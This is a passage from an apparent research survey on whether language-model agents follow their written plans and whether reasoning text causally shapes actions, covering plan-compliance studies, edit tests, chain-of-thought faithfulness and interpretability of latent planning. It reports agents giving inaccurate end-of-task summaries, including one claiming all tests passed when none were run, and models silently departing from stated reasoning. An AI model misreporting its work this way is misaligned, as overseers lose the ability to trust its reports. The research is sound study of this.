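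Liu and colleagues then deleted the plan from the instructions. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, and GPT-5 mini still went through most of these phases. Both fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The DeepSeek models often just navigated and patched, and their success rates fell much more, especially DeepSeek-R1's. How closely an agent complied with the plan was therefore a poor guide to how much the plan influenced it. Devstral-small's actions matched the plan, though it did almost as well without one, while DeepSeek-R1 often failed to follow the plan but did much worse without it.

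Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did without a plan. Nobody asked for such a test in either case, so the difference suggests that the models responded to what the remaining plan contained. Some of the harm came from formatting errors. In 349 attempts with the incomplete plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format, and the errors eventually ended the run. The same fault appeared in 413 attempts when the only change was a request to summarise the work at the end.

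The most direct test of whether the order in the text mattered used a plan that put the patch before reproduction. Devstral-small mostly kept its usual order. Its average POC in successful runs was 0.75, exactly the score of a run that follows the standard order despite the change. Its near-perfect compliance with the standard plan therefore came largely from habit. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan specified, but it had already tended to skip reproduction.

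Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models, although compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think the reminders keep the plan from losing influence as the context fills up. They did not test reminders with other content, so the benefit might come from refocusing the model on the task rather than from the plan's particular steps.

On 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that models are less likely to have seen in training, average compliance was 13% lower. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may have different rates.

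### When agents write their own plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far agents departed from plans they had written themselves during ordinary work. They reduced each plan, and each log of tool calls, to a sequence of six types of action, including reading, writing and executing. Divergence is then

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where P is the plan, L is the log and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The date-parser list becomes read, write, write, execute. If the agent skips the failing test, its log might be read, read, write, execute. The longest common subsequence is read, write, execute, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. However, an agent that edited the user manual in place of writing the test would score 0, because both actions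 count as writing.

Of the 5,851 sessions, 2,646 had both a log and a plan that the researchers could recover. In these sessions, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. The researchers judged abandonment by whether the log contained the planned types of action.

These figures are rough, and the errors go in both directions. The median plan had six steps and the median log had 59 actions, so a short series of common types will often appear somewhere in the log by chance, which hides real departures from the plan. But about a fifth of the extracted steps in the hand check described earlier were not in the agent's text, so some apparent departures may be from steps the agent never stated. The extraction still passed the accuracy threshold the researchers had set beforehand, with an F1 of 0.81 against a minimum of 0.75. The researchers also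 pooled task lists with prose plans, which overlap so little that a study of either kind alone would get a different result.

Divergence had no detectable link with whether a developer later changed or removed lines that the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). A high divergence score, by itself, is therefore not a sign that the work needed correcting. Some departures may still be harmful, since improvements to bad plans and lapses from good ones could cancel out.

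Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested Suchman's idea about reconstruction, using the summaries that agents write when they finish. For each of 2,327 sessions, they calculated how much of the summary's sequence of actions also occurred in the plan and subtracted how much of it occurred in the log. A positive score means that the summary is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. The median score was zero, but scores rose as agents' actions diverged further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55). In the sessions with the most divergence, the summaries generally resembled the abandoned plan more than the actions.

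Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the score can't be positive. The evidence for drift is the positive scores at high divergence, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The scores are coarse, because the median report made only four claims.

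A second check on the method failed. A language model had judged whether the logs supported the claims in the reports, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of 99 claims. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts, and the drift score doesn't use them. Their hand-checked examples include a report that all tests had passed in a session where the agent had run none. An agent's own statement that it followed its plan is thus weak evidence that it did. The figures may not carry over to other settings, since 83% of all sessions came from Claude Code and the analysis left out sessions without a recoverable plan.

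### Declared plans under a stricter test

Oota and colleagues counted a Plan+ReAct run as passing only if every step that could be scored had a matching action and the matches were in the planned order. Extra actions in between were allowed. They tested three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average percentage of runs that passed.

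| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Runs with longer plans passed less often. On ALFWorld, between 37% and 50% of runs with four or five planned steps passed, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. An all-or-nothing test would produce some decline even if agents were equally reliable at every step. An agent with an 85% chance of completing each step would complete 52% of four-step plans and 27% of eight-step plans. The agents were also limited to 24 actions, so some may have run out of actions before finishing a long plan.

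It was often unclear whether an agent had followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic test agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. In one run, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then look for a second pillow and do the same. The agent found both on an armchair, tried to pick up both, carried one to the sofa and went back for the other. It achieved the plan's goal without needing to look for the second pillow.

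Oota and colleagues found that putting the plan in the context helped little or not at all. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks without a written plan and 48% with one, while on SWE-bench Verified its score fell from 38% to 36% with the plan. The executors that dispatch steps did better, but not always because they enforced a plan. On ALFWorld, the predefined executor, which goes through a fixed list, raised DeepSeek-V4 to 56%, Qwen3.6 from 54% to 55%, and Gemma-4 from 15% to 52%. DeepSeek-V4's best result, 92%, came from the search executor, which gets several attempts at each task.

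They also tested whether the models chose planning modes to suit the task. They shuffled each model's declared modes among the tasks, keeping the count of each mode the same, and found that the real declarations did not reliably lead to more success than the shuffled ones. A model may still choose individual steps for good reasons, but there was little sign that its choice of mode depended on the task.

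### What a match or a departure can show

A departure from a plan may be a sensible revision. After setting aside tasks with inconsistent results, Liu and colleagues found 4 to 16 bugs per model that the model fixed only without the standard plan. In many of these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to pass it. Skipping the test would have been better in those cases, although the researchers also suspect that the models had seen some of the fixes in training.

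An agent can also seem to depart from a plan while still following it. Agre and Chapman recorded pairs of people playing video games. When one player called "Turn left!", the other sometimes turned right first to shoot a monster and then went left, and both treated the instruction as carried out. If we only counted matching steps, we would record a violation. To tell whether an agent revised its plan or neglected it, we need to know what the agent had learned just before it departed from the plan, and whether it changed the written plan first.

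A match between plan and actions is also hard to interpret. When code dispatches the steps, the code produces the correct order, so the order is little evidence about the model. When no code does, the plan and the actions may match because something else caused both. If developers supply the plan, researchers can check for this by changing the plan while keeping the model and the task the same, as with the reordered plan that exposed Devstral-small's habit.

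When an agent writes its own plan, the same weights and the same task produce both the plan and the tool calls. Even perfect compliance over thousands of runs therefore could not show whether the agent was using the plan or would have taken the same actions without it. To find out, experimenters have to edit the plan before the agent acts and see whether its actions change to match.

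## Whether the written text causes the actions

In a case like the date-parser repair, editing the plan can show whether the plan affects what the agent does, but the result depends on what the edit removes and what replaces it.

### Two routes from task to action

Let Q be the task, including everything in the context except the plan, let M be the written plan, and let A be the next action. Q can affect A through the plan, because the task leads the model to write M, which then affects A (Q → M → A). Q can also affect A directly, because the model still has the bug report and the code in its context when it acts (Q → A). An effect that passes through M is an example of causal mediation.

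The notation do(M = m′), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the plan to m′ whatever the agent would have written. This differs from finding m′ in a log, where a plan about dates with dots suggests that the user probably reported a problem with dots. When an experimenter types the same plan into the context, it carries no information about what the user reported, so any change in the action has to come from the plan. Language models suit this kind of experiment well because their next-token probabilities depend on the tokens in the context, whoever wrote them, whereas nobody can directly replace a person's intention.

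Suppose that in task q the parser misreads dates with slashes, and in task q′ it misreads dates with dots. M(q) and M(q′) are the plans the agent would write for each, and x is the action of opening the code for dots. The two effects on x are then

- direct effect = P(A = x | Q = q′, do(M = M(q))) − P(A = x | Q = q, do(M = M(q)))
- mediated effect = P(A = x | Q = q, do(M = M(q′))) − P(A = x | Q = q, do(M = M(q)))

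The direct effect is the change in the agent's actions when the task changes and the plan stays the same. The mediated effect is the change in its actions when the task stays the same and the agent gets the plan it would have written for the other task. The two don't have to add up to the total effect, since an agent might rely on its plan more in one task than in the other.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a strict standard for models that write reasoning while driving cars. If someone overwrites the stated manoeuvre "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's path must turn right, and the camera image must affect the path only through the text, so that its direct effect is zero. They add that text can agree perfectly with the driving and still fail this standard, because the model may have computed the path without using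 the text. A plan can guide action without meeting this standard. The people who followed Agre and Chapman's directions to the subway were guided by them even though they also looked at the streets.

### Four edits

Experimenters have four main ways of changing the text, and each isolates something different.

- *Deletion* removes the plan. A change in the action then shows the combined effect of the plan's content, its extra tokens and the practice of reasoning before acting.
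- *Truncation* keeps the beginning and cuts the rest. If the model already chooses the same action after two sentences, the remaining sentences made no difference to the choice. If it chooses the same action with everything cut, it may have settled the matter before it wrote anything.
- *Filler* of equal length replaces the plan with dots or neutral words. The network does some computation for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it acts, whatever the words mean. Filler keeps this extra computation but removes the content.
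- *A contrary plan* sets out different steps in the same form. It predicts a particular new action, so the experimenter can distinguish guidance by content from mere disruption.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. An agent chooses between writing a failing test (X) and patching the code immediately (Y). Its own plan recommends X, and the experimenter runs 100 cases with each kind of text.

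| Text in the context | Picks X | Picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Its own plan | 90 | 10 |
| No plan | 60 | 40 |
| Filler of equal length | 62 | 38 |
| A plan for Y | 30 | 70 |

Having the plan raises the rate of choosing X from 60% to 90%, or 30 percentage points. Filler raises it from 60% to 62%, so 2 of the 30 points come from the extra tokens and the other 28 come from the plan's content. With 100 cases per row, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 62% is about 7 points, so a real experiment of this size couldn't distinguish the 2 points from zero. The 28 points would be well beyond chance.

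Deleting a plan can make it look unimportant when the plan and the agent's habits favour the same action. If two people push a car that either could move alone, the car still moves when one of them stops. In this example, deleting the plan reduces the choice of X from 90 cases out of 100 to 60, but replacing it with a plan for Y reduces it to 30. The first drop therefore does not show that the agent uses its plan in only 30 cases. The plan for Y sets the text against the habit, and the agent usually follows the text. In the 30 cases where it still picks X, the task or the habit outweighs the plan.

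### Where the tests come from

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed tests of this kind for question answering. Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text reflects the process that produced the answer or action. They reasoned that if a model has settled on its answer before it writes the reasoning, changing the reasoning will not change the answer. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In different tests, they truncated the reasoning, inserted a mistake into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots.

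On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Paraphrasing the reasoning did little harm, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could often answer without reasoning. If so, a model's reliance on its text depends on how hard the task is for that model, and rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current rates.

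Later researchers have changed the details, and tests with similar names can differ. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a filler test that replaces the whole text with a single "...". This is closer to deletion, since the filler no longer matches the length of the text. The reasoning scores 1 for faithfulness if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, so any change counts, whether or not the content of the reasoning explains it.

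### Agents choosing actions

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring the mediated effect as defined above. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. At each step it gets the current grid but no record of earlier moves. It writes some reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down.

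They first cut the reasoning short at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a move immediately. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 when the cut came in the first tenth of the text and 0.92 when it came in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. So the model's preference was still developing as it wrote, but much of the text came after the choice had settled.

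For 396 mismatched pairs of decisions, the researchers then combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They used about 10%, 50% or 90% of the other decision's reasoning. At all three lengths, the model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a higher average probability (0.60 to 0.67) than the move that matched the prompt (0.13 to 0.17).

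This is a large mediated effect, but the plan may not be responsible for all of it. Much of the reasoning before the model settles on a move describes the grid, so transplanting reasoning from another decision changes the stated facts as well as the stated intention. The transplanted reasoning may give a different position for the agent, and the model may then move correctly for that position.

Okcu and colleagues also ran a narrower test that left the existing reasoning in place and added one sentence saying that, on a second look, another move was correct. In 201 cases, the sentence named the model's second choice at that point, which was not the move it eventually made. The model always switched to the named move when the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability had been 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed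 the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The content of the sentence mattered a good deal, but less when the model already strongly preferred a move.

Deleting a model's reasoning and replacing it with contrary text can have very different effects. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on 400 choices between an expert's action and a worse alternative in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The model chose after its own reasoning, with no reasoning, or after a plausible but wrong rationale that the researchers had inserted as if the model had written it. They repeated the test with a copy of the model that they had trained with rewards for picking the expert's action in such pairs. The table gives percentages.

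| Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct after a wrong rationale | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Chose the action the wrong rationale favoured | 81.75 | 28.25 |

Deleting the original model's reasoning left its accuracy about the same, which suggests that the reasoning hardly mattered, although changes in individual choices may have cancelled out. Yet the model followed a planted rationale in 81.75% of cases. Deleting the retrained model's reasoning lowered its accuracy by almost 6 points, but that model followed the planted rationale in only 28.25% of cases. The retrained model therefore appears to rely more on its text in the deletion test, and the original model in the planted-rationale test.

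A likely explanation is that the original model had little basis for choosing an action apart from the planted rationale, since it picked the right one of two actions slightly less than half the time. The retrained model could usually identify the better action. This fits the grid experiment, in which a contrary sentence had less effect when the preference was firm. Even so, the wrong rationale lowered the retrained model's accuracy by about 36 points compared with its own reasoning, close to the original model's drop of 43.

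Filler can also mislead. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with filler of equal length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking.

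In the invented example, filler had almost the same effect as no plan, and the model behaved sensibly in both cases. Here, disturbing the usual form of the reasoning pushed the model towards a bad habit, so Mendi and Bent don't attribute the whole 27.7% to lost content. Their evidence that content matters is the 12.6-point gap between the two edits, which suggests that the first half of the real reasoning kept some decisions the same as they would have been with the full text. They call this effect modest, and it varied between training runs. The gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points after three runs of reinforcement learning with the same reward.

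Text that an agent did not write can control its actions almost completely. In an experiment in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026), two models, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, chose among six action codes. When given only the field that determined the correct code, both models always chose correctly. When given the field from a different case, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%. However, the field contained the action code itself, so it was more like an instruction than a plan. Jia uses "causal" only for the effects of such controlled edits and makes no claim about the models' inner reasoning.

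### Answering questions

Results from question answering don't transfer directly to agents. Mendi and Bent point out that an agent can be right to do nothing, whereas a question always calls for an answer, and that acting wrongly and failing to act can do different amounts of harm. A model may also have memorized the answer to a question during training, so that it doesn't need the reasoning.

Memory probably explains much of what *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) found. The paper's title refers to agents, but the experiments concern answers to questions. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step in GPT-4o's reasoning, had the model regenerate the remaining steps, and had another model judge how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed nearly the same in 92% of general knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematical ones. In one case the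 altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the final answer hardly changed. The percentages are rough at best, because Khanzadeh describes 500 questions in the setup but 30 audited traces in the results.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used invented words so that the model could not answer from memory. The prompt lists made-up facts, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of them, stating the result of each step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the result of one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They could predict the new answer because they knew where the altered chain led. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases.

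They then left the text alone and changed the model's internal activity at the words stating the step, copying in activity from a run in which the underlying fact was different. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activity to a random place. They conclude that text editing overstates how much stated steps matter, since a model may be rereading an altered transcript. Part of the gap between text editing and activity copying may come from the copying method, because changing the activity at the original fact in the prompt, which should have nearly the maximum effect, worked only 83% of the time.

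Rereading is a distraction for a researcher who wants to know whether the text expresses a computation inside the network, but it is how a written plan is supposed to work. A run that opens a progress file and does what it finds there is using the plan, even if nothing inside the network corresponded to the plan beforehand. The 88.2% is therefore the more relevant figure for written plans, although looking up made-up facts is far simpler than repairing software.

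The largest of these studies, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), tests both causal influence and consistency. It inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue, using 7,186 problems and 12 open-weight models. It counted only cases where the flawed reasoning contradicted the position the model had taken by itself. To be faithful, an output had to change position in the later reasoning or in the answer because of the flawed reasoning. It also had to be consistent both with and without the insertion, with any change of position openly explained.

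By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, and fewer occurred because the text had no influence. Some models continued from the flawed reasoning and then gave a different answer without mentioning the change, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where an error must be corrected for the solution to work, and highest for legal questions (70%). Oddly, the definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it openly rejects the flawed reasoning and returns to its original position, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed.

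### Unnatural edits and later repairs

Experimenters often insert text that the model would almost never have written, so its reaction may show little about how it uses its own plans. Lanham and colleagues found that long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, and they suggest this may be because such rows are unlike anything in the training data. A contrary plan looks more normal, but the model may treat it as someone else's. Han and colleagues had this problem with closed models, whose reasoning they could not edit directly. They supplied flawed reasoning through the conversation instead, and the models often treated it as input from the user, so a model that followed it may only have been obeying the user.

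A better experiment would swap plans that the same model has written for the same task. If an agent attempts the date-parser repair fifty times, some of its plans may put the patch before the test. An experimenter could insert one of these into a run where the agent had planned to test first. Both plans would then be in the model's own style and fit the bug. The transplants in the grid world fell short of this because the text came from the same model but from a different situation.

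Tests that let the model continue writing after an edit are hard to interpret, because the model may correct the edit. Khanzadeh found that the model often corrected the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. Khanzadeh took this as proof that the reasoning is not essential to the answer, but the written correction may have caused the model to return to it. Suppose an experimenter inserts "patch the code for dots", and the agent writes "wait, the report is about slashes" and opens the right code. The agent may have opened the right code because it wrote the correction. To find out, the experimenter would have to edit the correction as well.

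The grid-world and household experiments avoided this problem by making the model choose immediately after the edited text. But they probably overstate how much text influences an agent in ordinary work, where the agent can reason further or look at the code before it acts. Tests that let the model keep reasoning measure how much of the text's immediate effect remains.

### Causes and accurate accounts

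A text can cause an action without accurately explaining why the agent took it. In the household tasks, the original model usually did what the planted rationales recommended, but they could not have described reasoning the model had done, because the researchers had inserted them. The mismatch is harder to detect when the agent writes the plan itself. An agent might write "a failing test will confirm the fault" when it actually lists tests out of habit. The item could still cause it to write the test, although the stated reason had nothing to do with why the agent listed it.

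An agent can also accurately predict its next step in text that has no effect on that step. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning which influences the answer can be unfaithful. They had no independent way of knowing how the model reached its answers, so their tests could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that a text was faithful.

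A written plan can guide an agent even if it gives the wrong reasons for its steps, just as a shopping list guides a shopper even if the reasons written beside the items are untrue. Whether the steps guide the agent depends only on how it responds to them. An accurate account of the reasons is needed only to explain why the agent chose those steps.

### Which conditions the evidence supports

Of the five conditions for an explicit plan, these experiments best support guidance by content. The strongest evidence comes from edits for which researchers predicted a particular action and included a control. In the grid world, a single sentence usually produced the move it recommended, while a neutral sentence seldom changed anything. The household experiment supports the same conclusion. Both experiments also support usability by the system itself, because a model cannot act on the steps in a text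 without extracting them. But this evidence is about text in general. Most of these texts recommended one move or one choice, and none was a sequence of steps for an agent to carry out over a long job. The closest evidence on sequences is the SWE-agent study described earlier, in which one model mostly kept its usual order after the researchers moved the patch forward in the supplied plan. How much a plan guides an agent therefore seems to depend on the model and on how strongly the model already tends towards another course of action.

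The edits provide little evidence that agents choose steps because of the results they expect. An agent that follows planted text is acting on a recommendation it did not produce and may not have assessed. The retrained model's frequent refusals in the household tasks suggest some assessment of the options, but they don't show how a model arrives at a plan of its own. To test that, researchers would need to change what the agent has reason to expect before it writes the plan. For example, they could tell it that the project has no way of running tests and see whether "write a failing test" disappears from the list.

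Persistence with revision is also largely untested here, since the action experiments end after a single choice. *Project Ariadne* and *RFEval* show that models can depart from a flawed line of reasoning, sometimes without acknowledging it, but those models were answering questions and had no plan to update. In the date-parser repair, an experimenter could test persistence by changing "patch the code for slashes" to "patch the code for dots" in the progress file between the two runs. If the agent then patched the code for dots, the stored plan would have guided it. If it compared the file with the bug report, corrected the entry and then patched the code for slashes, that would be evidence of revision. Editing the corrected entry again could show whether the agent was still using the file. None of the experiments discussed here altered an agent's own task list or progress file partway through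 a job. Whether the planner in such a case would be the model or the whole agent system is a separate question.

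## Planning that happens inside the model and not in the text

Editing a written plan can show that later actions depend on it, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the plan. In the date-parser repair, the model might have planned in words as it wrote the task list. The list might instead be the product of planning inside the network that finished before the first item was written. Or the model might have chosen a course of action and then written an account of it.

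### Generating a plan and selecting one

In Carlsmith's example of the business plan, described earlier, a model generates a good plan without choosing its words for what they will cause.

The model could be making two choices in this example. It might recommend a shop near the station because more people walk past it, which would be a choice between business strategies. It might also write "near the station" because of what the user will do after reading it, which would be a choice of text for its consequences. It could compare locations carefully without considering the effects of its text. The two choices are more closely related in an agent, because the agent will carry out the listed steps itself. If it lists a failing test because the test would confirm the fault, it has chosen a future action for its expected result.

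The best evidence of selection would be a choice that changes when the model's predictions change. Written alternatives and forecasts are not enough, since a model can write them without their influencing what it does.

A model can carry out a search of this kind in its reasoning text. Suppose it writes that it could patch the slash branch immediately, but would then not know whether the fault was really there. It then writes that a failing test would take one more step and settle the question, so it chooses the test. Proposing an option, predicting its result and rejecting it each take a modest amount of computation, and the text records what the model has ruled out. STRIPS kept similar records in the computer's memory while it looked for a way to get the box into the hall. The text would then be part of the search, not just a description of it. An experimenter could check this by changing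 a prediction, such as by inserting a claim that the project's tests take nine hours to run, and seeing whether the model's choice changes.

In a grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues, the agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, so the agent was not simply justifying a move it had fixed at the start. The researchers also asked the agent about the state of the grid at 7,084 points in its reasoning. Its uncertainty fell as its choice settled, but individual changes in its stated beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred move. In three cases they describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

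Another of their measures suggests that reasoning does help to connect beliefs with choices. They estimated the model's beliefs about the grid from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state, V. The belief–action gap is then

R = max over moves a of E[V(state after a)] − E[V(state after the chosen move)]

where E is the average over the states the model might believe it is in. A gap of zero means that the model chose the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. These are rough figures. The inferred values came from separate fits for the two conditions, and they predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, where random guessing among four moves would get 25%.

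### Rhymes prepared before the line

A network can also prepare words before writing them. It has a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can partly break these activations down into features, patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as rabbits or words ending in "-ight".

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although a model that produces one token at a time could wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

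The researchers then changed the activations at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with that word. In the carrot poem, the change worked only at the line break. This is like editing a written plan to see whether the output changes, except that the edit is made inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features.

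Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this kind of evidence into a definition of latent planning. It isn't enough that researchers can read a future word from the activations. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, they could probably predict its later outputs from its activations, although counting in twos requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions:

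- *Forward planning*: an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later than the very next token.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and this may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. This is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" first whichever city it represented.

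Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The largest model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. This is planning in both senses, though only one word ahead.

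The same models planned forward but hardly backward when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound, and the larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words in between led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models usually began the second line with little planning, then used the sound from the end of the first line as they neared the end of the second. This is closer to Pengi, a game-playing program with no stored plan, than to STRIPS.

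*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model's activations can contain information about a coming rhyme and still have almost no effect on it. Ma and Rui trained small classifiers (probes) to predict a couplet's rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of three open families, the probes did much better there than at the next token. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer. These two models still relied on the activations at the last word of the first line, and changing those did change the rhyme.

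Size alone doesn't explain the difference. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also failed this test.

Newer evidence comes from a larger Claude model, Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe Opus 4.6's activations in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activations. At the line break of the carrot poem, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time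 and some of the lines were odd. The descriptions can also contain false details, so the change in the rhyme is better evidence of planning than the description alone.

Each of these plans is for a single word, usually less than a line away. The model may be considering alternatives when "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, but nothing in these experiments resembles a four-step repair, in which the result of one step determines the next.

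Models can also work out intermediate results without writing them down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. They used a method that translates the activations at each layer into words the model is disposed to say. Partway through the word "crookedly", the translation included "nine" at later layers, then "seven", and then the rest of "crookedly" at the final layers. The network seems to have done two steps of arithmetic that don't appear in the text.

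### Choices settled before the reasoning ends

If a model reaches its decision before its reasoning ends, the rest of the text may describe a choice it has already made. Researchers can look for this by training a probe on the activations or by stopping the model early and forcing it to answer. Okcu and colleagues used forced answers in the grid world, where the preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could also identify the point at which the model committed to a move in the text. The preference had settled before that point in 99.87% of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens.

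Across the 35,379 points before the text first mentioned a move as a decision, the average probability of the eventual move rose just as much as it did overall, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already named. A reader of the reasoning would therefore usually have learned the decision several hundred tokens later than someone who interrupted the model.

The text written after the model commits to a move could still have changed its choice. Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes, so they can identify it only by looking back over the finished text. A person who rereads a contract before signing it has usually decided to sign, but would stop on finding a bad clause. Similarly, the model may have used the second half of its reasoning to check its choice and found nothing wrong. The sentence-insertion test described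 earlier supports this, since adding one sentence often changed the model's choice even when it strongly preferred another move.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to redirect the model by editing its activations during reasoning, but this gave them only limited control over the move. Transplanting reasoning from another decision had a strong effect. Perhaps most of the decision in this task is in the text. The edits may also have missed the activations that matter, so their weak effect is not good evidence that the network contains no decision.

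### Why long problems may need text

The structure of the network gives a general reason to expect some planning to take place in the text.

1. On each pass, the activations go through a fixed number of layers, L. Within a layer, the network processes all the tokens in parallel, so a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before can be only about L layers long.
2. Activations pass from lower layers to higher ones, including from earlier tokens to later ones. They never go from a high layer back to a low one. A longer text therefore doesn't lengthen the chain by itself.
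3. Choosing a token is the exception. The choice depends on the top layer, and the chosen token then enters the bottom layer on the next pass. A model that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of up to about T × L layers.
4. Some problems need chains that grow with the size of the problem, so beyond a certain size the model has to write down intermediate results.

With 60 layers and 500 tokens of reasoning, for example, the limit on sequential computation rises from 60 layers to about 30,000. A standard example of a problem thought to need such computation is following a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. Theorists have long believed that no fixed number of parallel steps is enough for every length of series.

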